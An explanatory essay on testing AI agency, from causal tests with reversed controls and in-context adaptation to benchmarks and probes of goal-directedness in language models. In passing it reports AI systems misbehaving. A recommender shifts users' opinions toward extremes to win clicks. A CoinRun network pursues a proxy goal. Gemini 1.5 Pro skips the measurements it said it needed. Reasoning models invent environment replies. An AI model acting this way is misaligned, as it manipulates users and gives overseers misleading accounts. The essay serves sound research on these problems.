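We can call the students' market one agent if we want to predict where the goods will go. Hallgren defends choosing descriptions this way, arguing that fields attribute agency differently because they need to predict different things. But calling this market one agent depends on the experiment's fixed money values, which make the total gain well defined. Ann and Ben have no such values, and an observer who treated them as one consumer would wrongly expect them to want fewer apples when apples became more expensive.

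## What the causal test says about trained networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until it performs a task well. Developers usually fix the weights before using the network, which leaves a *frozen policy*. In 2022 Kenton and colleagues concluded that the training process is an agent under their definition, but that the frozen policy in general is not. If an experimenter changed the effects of the network's actions, retraining would produce a different policy, but the frozen policy would behave as before. Similarly, the thermostat passes the causal test only together with its designers. The qualification "in general" matters more for networks than for the thermostat, because some networks can change their behaviour a great deal while their weights stay fixed.

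### Moving the cheese and reversing the controls

Suppose a network steers the mouse on the three squares, and there is no ice. Its input is the side the cheese is on, and its output is the command "left" or "right". If we move the cheese from the right to the left, the network sends "left" instead of "right". It is applying the same rule, "send the command for the side where the cheese is", to a new input, so the change in its output only looks like adaptation.

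Now suppose we reverse the controls, so that "left" moves the mouse right. This changes a mechanism variable, the rule by which a command determines the mouse's position. A network that pursues the cheese should now send "left" when the cheese is on the right. If the network can see only the cheese, it can't make this switch, because its input is the same whether the controls are normal or reversed, and a fixed function gives the same output for the same input.

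Kenton and colleagues analyse a closely related setup from Langlois and Everitt. In it, a human can override the action a system chooses, and an ideal agent that knows when this will happen chooses differently. Reversed controls are the extreme case, since they replace every command with its opposite.

The table shows how four systems would ideally do in the 20 trials after a reversal.

| System | How it can learn of the reversal | Trials with cheese | Causal test |
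|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network with fixed weights | It can't | 0 | Fails |
| The same network, retrained | Rewards during training | 20, once retrained | Passes together with its training |
| Recurrent network with fixed weights, trained on many tasks | It sees the first trial go wrong | 19 | Passes if its memory lasts from trial to trial |
| Language model with fixed weights | Its prompt mentions the reversal | 20 | Passes if it acts on the information |

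A feedforward network processes each input once and keeps no record of it. A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back into itself at the next step, which gives it a memory. But a feedforward network could also adapt if its input included the last command and where the mouse then went, because the input would show, for example, that a "left" command had moved the mouse right. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, work much like this. They take in a long stretch of recent text or events, called the *context*, all at once.

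Retraining doesn't always work either. Suppose the training program records where the mouse moved instead of which command the network sent. In those records, moving right earns cheese when the cheese is on the right, so training will keep reinforcing the command "right", which now moves the mouse left.

### A recommender that adapts only through retraining

The content recommender discussed earlier is a practical case where the causal test gives different results for the training process and the frozen policy. Its developers reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Suppose it shows each user one video in each of ten sessions. Users click on moderate videos half the time. They click on extreme videos 30% of the time at first, but the first extreme video changes their opinions, and after that they click on them 70% of the time. Ten moderate videos get 5 clicks on average,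 and ten extreme ones get 0.3 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.6.

If the developers fit the user model to records of past users, the model will predict a user's total clicks from their original opinions. A recommender trained on those predictions will then show extreme videos, even though nobody rewarded it for changing users' opinions.

Suppose people's opinions stop responding to extreme videos, so that ten extreme videos now get only 3 clicks. After the developers collect new records, refit the user model and retrain the recommender, it will switch to moderate videos. The policy has responded to a change in how recommendations affect people, so the recommender and its training together pass the causal test. The frozen recommender fails because it keeps showing extreme videos.

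The developers could instead predict every click as if the user's opinions had stayed the same. Whether or not people were resistant, the predictions would then be 5 clicks for moderate videos and 3 for extreme ones, so the recommender would show moderate videos.

The frozen recommender fails the test, but that shouldn't reassure anyone, because it changes ordinary users' opinions as effectively as it would if it could adapt. This is a good reason to follow Kenton and colleagues' advice that the system to test for goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created it.

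### Networks that adapt while their weights stay fixed

*In-context adaptation* is a change in a network's behaviour that its recent inputs cause while its weights stay fixed. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with scrambled controls in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer on many tasks to predict the best action, given the current state and a record of what various actions had done in that task. In one set of tasks, it had to reach a corner of a grid, but the researchers shuffled the effects of its five commands (four directions and staying put), which might swap left and right, for example.

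The researchers tested the network on 20 shuffles not used in training. With a record of only 100 interactions, it found the best policy every time and earned the maximum average reward of 83. When it gathered its own record, it was close to the best policy after one episode.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a network trained this way acts like *posterior sampling*, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and then takes the best action for that hypothesis. This helps explain why the training tasks matter so much. Suppose the floor is icy again, so that the mouse goes the opposite way to its command one time in four with normal controls and three times in four with reversed ones. If one training task in ten had reversed controls, the odds of a reversal start at 1 to 9 and triple each time the mouse goes the opposite way. They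 are even after two such trials and 3 to 1 after three. If no training task had reversed controls, an exact Bayesian learner would start with a probability of zero, and no number of trials could raise it.

Varied training doesn't always teach a network to adapt when its actions change. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) tested Algorithm Distillation, an earlier method that trains a transformer on records of another program learning a task, to teach it how to improve. Each action was a sequence of three moves on a grid, and the training set contained 50 of the 125 possible sequences. The transformer's success rate dropped when the researchers reordered the actions, and adding reordered sets to the training data didn't help.

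Sinii and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's output layer, which ties each output to one particular action. Their own design, Headless-AD, gives every action a new random code at each training step, so the network must infer each code's effect from context. It did well with reordered actions and with actions absent from its training. The size of the task may also explain why Lee and colleagues' simpler network succeeded where Algorithm Distillation failed, since five commands can be ordered in only 120 ways and 50 actions in about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

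By 2025 developers were deliberately training for this ability in much richer settings. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a system that plays video games and works out what its controls do by watching the effects of its earlier actions. During training, the developers sometimes hid the descriptions of the controls and randomly rescaled the mouse movements. They also excluded the first steps of each recording from the training signal, because the system didn't yet have enough history to judge what its controls did.

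*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares two recent systems that adapt to unfamiliar games without the usual training on each one. REGENT (2025) looks up demonstrations, and Twin (2026) experiments to infer the rules. Twin comes closer to meeting the causal test. If someone reversed the controls, REGENT would presumably need demonstrations from a player who had already mastered the new controls, while Twin could discover the change by experimenting.

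*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with its weights fixed, in simulated environments with noise and hidden variables. With a prompt about causal reasoning, the model scored 0.163. The score rose to 0.678 when a separate procedure checked the result of each action before updating the system's memory, but a planner with no language model scored 0.680, so the improvement came from the memory and not from the model. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

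### What remains of the 2022 verdict

The verdict still holds for a network that receives no information about the results of its actions, but not for every network with fixed weights. Lee and colleagues' transformer and Headless-AD both change what they do when their actions have different effects. Some of the researchers behind the causal test soon allowed for such adaptation. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues placed language models at the highest of Dennett's levels of adaptation, which is learning from others, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

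Someone could defend the original verdict by arguing that these networks never change their policy. A network with fixed weights applies a single rule that maps its whole context to its next action, and news of a reversal is one more input to that rule. *Robust agents learn causal world models* describes adaptive agents this way, with a policy that takes the change in the environment as an input.

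This defence would make people fail the test too, because we could equally describe a person as following one fixed rule from everything that has ever happened to them to their next action. Dividing time into rounds, as before, avoids the problem. If each trial is a round, the network's policy is how it responds to the cheese in that trial, and this changes after a reversal.

The adaptation lasts only as long as the memory that stores it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) distinguishes changes in a model's context from changes in its weights, and points out that starting a new conversation removes only changes in the context. A language model that has learned in context to steer with reversed controls will therefore have to learn again in its next conversation, while a retrained network will not. So the system that passes the test is the network together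 with its context. Developers can make the adaptation last longer by giving the model notes that carry over between conversations.

### What a network must know to adapt

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that a system that keeps making good choices as its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An earlier section illustrated this theorem with the mouse on the ice. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition. To keep getting a good outcome despite disturbances, an agent must take account of whatever directly affects the outcome, then whatever affects those things, and so on back through the causes.

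The theorem also covers imperfect agents with small regret. In the earlier example, an observer could infer from the point at which a perfect mouse switched sides that the cheese had a probability of 0.9 of being on the right. If the mouse's choices can lower its chance of getting cheese by up to 0.01, it may switch slightly too early or too late, and the observer's estimate can fall anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92. With a regret of up to 0.05, the range is 0.82 to 1. For small regrets, the error is roughly proportional to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

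Several assumptions limit what the theorem says about real networks:

- The agent must cope with a very large set of changes, including every random mixture of simple changes to any variable in the environment.
- The best policy must depend on the environment, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to learn about it.
- The agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to discover the change needs at least as much knowledge.
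- The agent's action does not affect its utility by way of the environment.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so to judge who is most at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The last assumption excludes reversed controls. The mouse on the ice satisfies it only if we treat the mouse's step as a guess about where the cheese is and leave out the mouse's position, which is what the controls affect. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption. Its result covers agents that act through their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves around and handles tools.

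A related theorem is about new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. Its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that an observer can use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P of any particular result of an action, with an error of at most

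√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose "right" moves the mouse right with probability 0.75. The mouse can bet that this will happen at most k times in 100 attempts, or that it will happen more than k times. Its first action shows which bet it chose. An ideal mouse prefers the second bet when k is below 75 and the first when k is 75 or more, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability. For goals with 101 subgoals, the formula limits the error to 0.061 if the agent is perfect and 0.068 if δ is 0.2.

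In an experiment with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment, and the average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step need not have such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

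A network can have an accurate model of the world and still fail the causal test. For example, a feedforward network that takes its goal as an input could satisfy the 2025 theorem but fail when we reverse the controls. Its choices would reflect an accurate model of how the controls used to work, and it would keep making the same choices after the reversal.

Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a switch turns on two lamps, and one lamp powers the other. An agent that wants light needs to know only what the switch does. To predict what happens if someone removes a lamp, it also has to know which lamp powers the other.

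In-context adaptation also requires knowledge of recent events. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) therefore examines what an agent's memory must retain from its history, rather than what its policy must contain. The mouse on the ice would need to remember only the current odds that the controls are reversed, which is a single number.

### Making the network aware of the change

As with the mouse, a network's failure to respond counts against agency only if the network could have detected the change. The tester therefore has to know what information reaches the network and whether the network can use it. A recurrent network may need several trials in which it receives both its commands and their results as input. If the tester clears the network's memory after each trial, the network will fail no matter how well it can learn.

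Networks have one advantage over mice as experimental subjects. A tester can copy a network along with its memory and run one copy with normal controls and the other with reversed ones. Any lasting difference between the copies comes from the controls or from chance, and the tester can find out which by running more copies.

With a language model, the tester can use the prompt to describe the change, but the result may be hard to interpret. If the model behaves as before, it may not be pursuing the cheese, or it may have misunderstood the prompt or failed to work out what to do. Asking it where "left" will now take the mouse can help separate these explanations, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model will use the information when it acts.

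A model that does swap its commands may only be following what it takes to be an instruction. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* warns that the same response can come from a description or from the consequences of a model's own actions, and that the possible explanations differ between the two. The tester can therefore reverse the controls without telling the model and let it discover the change, or announce a reversal that hasn't happened. In the second case, a model that only follows instructions will keep sending the wrong commands, while one that is after the cheese should return to the normal ones once it sees the mouse moving away from it.

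## Measuring goal-directedness in trained networks and language models

Reversing a network's controls can show that it adapts, but not how strongly it pursues a goal. A score such as MEG could measure that, but it is hard to calculate in large environments, so researchers who study language models have mostly measured quantities that are easier to calculate.

### Trained policies against random ones

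Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to go beyond small gridworlds. They ask how someone might have produced a policy. One way is to pick actions at random. Another is to pick a reward function at random and work out a near-optimal policy for it. The score compares the two:

G = P(policy | optimised for random rewards) / P(policy | random actions)

These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on examples of both kinds. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a policy a probability p of being optimised, then G = p / (1 − p). A p of 0.8 gives a score of 4. The observer doesn't have to guess the goal, since the random rewards stand in for all possible goals.

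They first tried this on 10,000 random decision processes with ten states and four actions each. The best clue was how often a policy chose to stay in its current state. Every state had an action for staying, so a random policy stays at least a quarter of the time, while an optimal policy stays only where that is the best action.

They then further trained copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, using either every token (a word or piece of a word) or one randomly chosen token as the training signal. The single token was meant to resemble a *sparse* reward, which is close to zero in most situations and so requires planning ahead. A classifier given the copies' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds, even for copies trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens between the two, and its accuracy on fully trained copies was over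 70%.

The analogy with sparse rewards is weak, because predicting one token takes no more planning than predicting all of them. The classifier detected how the researchers trained a model, which may have little to do with whether the model pursues goals.

### What a model achieves and what it could achieve

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be careless, or it may just be bad at judging heights. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt and others, tries to separate the two. It defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities for a given goal:

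GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the best two averages 17 cm. If the model measures the blocks well enough to reach 16.8 cm but only reaches 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

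Everitt's team estimated the full-skill result from separate, smaller tasks. In one, the model only had to find the height of a single block. Each reading had a random error of about 10%, so one reading of a 7.5 cm block was typically off by 0.75 cm, while averaging nine readings would typically reduce the error to 0.25 cm. The team then simulated the towers the model would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. The other large tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, to build those towers despite random errors and distractions, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

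The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Most models fell short, especially on tasks that required measuring, and all of them took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did much worse than its skills allowed.

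The score depends on more than performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers specified for it, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so conversation length doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

The method assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. If the model in my example measured carelessly on those too, its estimated ceiling might be 16.2 cm, and its score would be 1. *GDM paper*, a forum commentary, adds that the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts, and that the benchmark looks saturated. The method also doesn't test a rival explanation that involves no goal. A short program that measured every block nine times and stacked the two tallest would also score about 1.

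### One model in many mazes

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before each move. They showed it a whole maze as text and prompted it to reach a goal square. They ran the model ten times in each of 300 mazes, which varied in size and wall density, and compared every move with the best available moves.

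In the smallest mazes, 7 squares by 7, 97.3% of moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in the largest, 15 by 15. The figure was 100% in mazes without inner walls and 66.6% in the densest. Harder mazes require more skill, so this decline is weak evidence about goals. Arghal and colleagues therefore also changed the mazes without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference.

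This is weaker evidence against a habit of moving right than it seems. Such a habit would help in some mazes and hurt in others, so its effects could cancel out over many random mazes and their mirror images. The perfect record in open mazes is better evidence.

Other mazes contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it could handle a task with an intermediate goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. In these mazes it reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key.

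Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, a score for the goal in the prompt would understate how well goals predict its behaviour, because "reach the goal and collect keys" would predict its moves better.

### Maps inside the network

The researchers next trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict something about the situation from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing its input). Using the activations from just before the model began to reason, the best probe identified the contents of about 70% to 75% of squares. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it located walls less precisely.

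Researchers can use a decoded map to check whether a mistaken move was reasonable given the model's internal map. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

I would give this figure less weight than they do. In an open maze, two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so many mistakes would count as optimal by chance even on a bad map. In the densest mazes, where usually only one move is right, just 37.4% of mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. Overall, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% in the true maze. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to forcing the probe to choose one position each for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidates raised the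 figure above that for the true maze, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used what the probes found, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, had no effect.

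### Better decisions from a blurrier map

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed up with the same model and 3,194 decisions in a 9-by-9 maze with a key and a door. They estimated its beliefs about the state of the maze with probes, and inferred how much it valued each state from its choices. They then calculated

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

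where both expectations use the decoded belief. Suppose a mouse gives a probability of 0.8 to the cheese being on the left, and cheese is worth 1. Stepping right has an expected value of 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the gap is 0.6. If the mouse steps left, the gap is zero, even if the cheese turns out to be on the right.

Both groups compared activations before and after the model wrote out its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues obtained the decisions before reasoning by making the model choose a move immediately.

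| Measurement | Study | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of squares decoded correctly | Arghal and colleagues | 75% | 60% |
| Next move decoded correctly | Arghal and colleagues | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Exact location decoded correctly | Okcu and colleagues | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Location decoded to within one square | Okcu and colleagues | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Average gap between belief and action | Okcu and colleagues | 0.467 | 0.268 |

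After reasoning, the model's behaviour improves and its actions fit its decoded beliefs better, but those beliefs are less precise. Examining only behaviour or only the decoded map would therefore miss one of these changes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's activity from the layout of the maze towards the next move. The model can also access the maze in its prompt, so it may not need a precise copy at the end of its reasoning, where the probes are applied.

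The size of the drop in the gap is uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for each stage, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. A few individual cases are clearer. In three of them, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

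### A goal that the model keeps rereading

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) obtained stronger evidence that a model uses the information researchers can read inside it. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B 253 programming tasks, each with two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They looked for a representation of the next step that appears before the model starts that step, works across programming languages and lasts until the model finishes the step.

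They found one in 122 *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. They could get a correct description of the next step from the activity of these heads more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write that step. When they transplanted this activity from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time.

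The representation persists because the model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has already written. When the researchers made a larger set of 250 heads read a different task description, the model switched to that task's next step about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues leave open whether this counts as having a goal. Some philosophical accounts require a single state that lasts until the agent succeeds, while others allow an agent to look up its goal again when needed. The researchers also report that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet unexpected obstacles. For anyone who thinks an agent should find another way to its goal, this is a stronger reason to doubt that the model has one.

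### Scoring intentions

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score to help decide how much human oversight an AI system needs. Evaluators rate the system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence:

score = (purpose + foresight + volition + commitment + coherence) / 5

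An average score below 1 is level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at averages of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. The protocol calls for planning problems, tasks that use software tools, and interruptions to see whether the system keeps to its plan. The only example is an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts and scores about 3.0. If an evaluator marked it one point lower on any dimension, it would drop from level 3 to level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari say that the method isn't validated and that they don't yet know how well evaluators would agree.

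The score may be useful for oversight, but it doesn't distinguish agents from devices. A backup program that resumes after every interruption could plausibly get 4 for purpose, commitment and coherence and 0 for the rest. Its average of 2.4 would put it at level 2.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes measuring how far a system's implied reward function is from that of an "ideal" agent, which seeks both new information and control over its surroundings. Kapelko does not apply the measure to any system. The measure would seem to rank a chess program whose only goal is winning below a less effective but more curious one.

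Tests on newer models tend to measure something narrower than goal-directedness. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) changes the information that should decide an action and checks whether the action changes with it. Given only that information, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max chose correctly every time, while the best result without it was 20.8%. But the information included a code for the right action, so a simple lookup table could have done the same. Jia explicitly makes no claim that the models are agents.

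*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) counted how often models mentioned the final objective in their plans for the board game Risk. Gemini did so in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with such plans and 4.1 on other turns. This doesn't show that stating the goal helped, because Gemini mentioned it more often when it was already close to winning. A model can also pursue an objective without mentioning it in its plans.

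### Skill, training conditions and prompted roles

A low score may reflect a lack of skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies cognitive scientists' distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance on a particular occasion. A model may fail a test because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible answers show that it has the relevant ability.

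Arghal and colleagues met this problem when they hid most of the maze until the model came near. GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking towards known dead ends, and so did the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. The researchers left these mazes out of the study because they couldn't tell a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that when situations vary in difficulty, evaluations often confuse what models tend to do with what they can do.

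A high score can also mislead if two goals coincide in all the situations tested. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid enemies and reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predicted the same moves. When the coin was elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end.

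Moving the coin isn't always enough to show whether a network pursues it, because the network may run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The trained network's behaviour near the coin was more informative, since it could jump against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. More varied training can prevent the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the network to collect them anywhere in the level.

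A language model's goal may come from a role in its prompt. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes Murray Shanahan and colleagues' view that a model in conversation is best understood as playing a character, and that much of its apparent goal-directedness comes from this. If the prompt counts as part of the system, the character's goal is the system's goal. But predicting what the model will do with a different prompt requires testing it without the role.

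*ANIMASK* (2026) compared the choices of six models with and without a character's description at 3,846 points in 40 stories. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's choice without the description was one the character would accept. Where they differed, the model was more cautious than the character. The models therefore seem to bring some tendencies of their own to a role, though caution in stories isn't necessarily a goal.

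### A formal test of a frontier model

A formal test of a frontier model, one of the most capable models available at the time, would need a list of goals and goal-free rules, chosen in advance, and a formula for comparing how well they predict the model's actions. The testers would also have to change what those actions do, in a way the model can discover, and measure separately whether it has the skill to respond. To learn about the model rather than a character it plays, they would have to repeat the test with different roles and with none.

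The block tasks could be adapted for this by secretly swapping two commands, so that "pick up a" picks up block b. Testers would first check that the model can work out the swap when that is its only task, and then see whether it still builds the tallest tower. They would compare the goal "build the tallest tower" with rules such as "measure each block once, then send the usual commands" as explanations of the model's behavior.

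No published study appears to have done all this with a frontier model. Everitt's team came closest, because they used a formula, measured skill separately and tested leading commercial models of early 2025. But they did not compare the models' behavior with goal-free rules, tested only goals given in the prompt, and left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. Arghal and colleagues say there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. Probing requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders, but outsiders could run the block experiment just by sending the model prompts and reading its replies.
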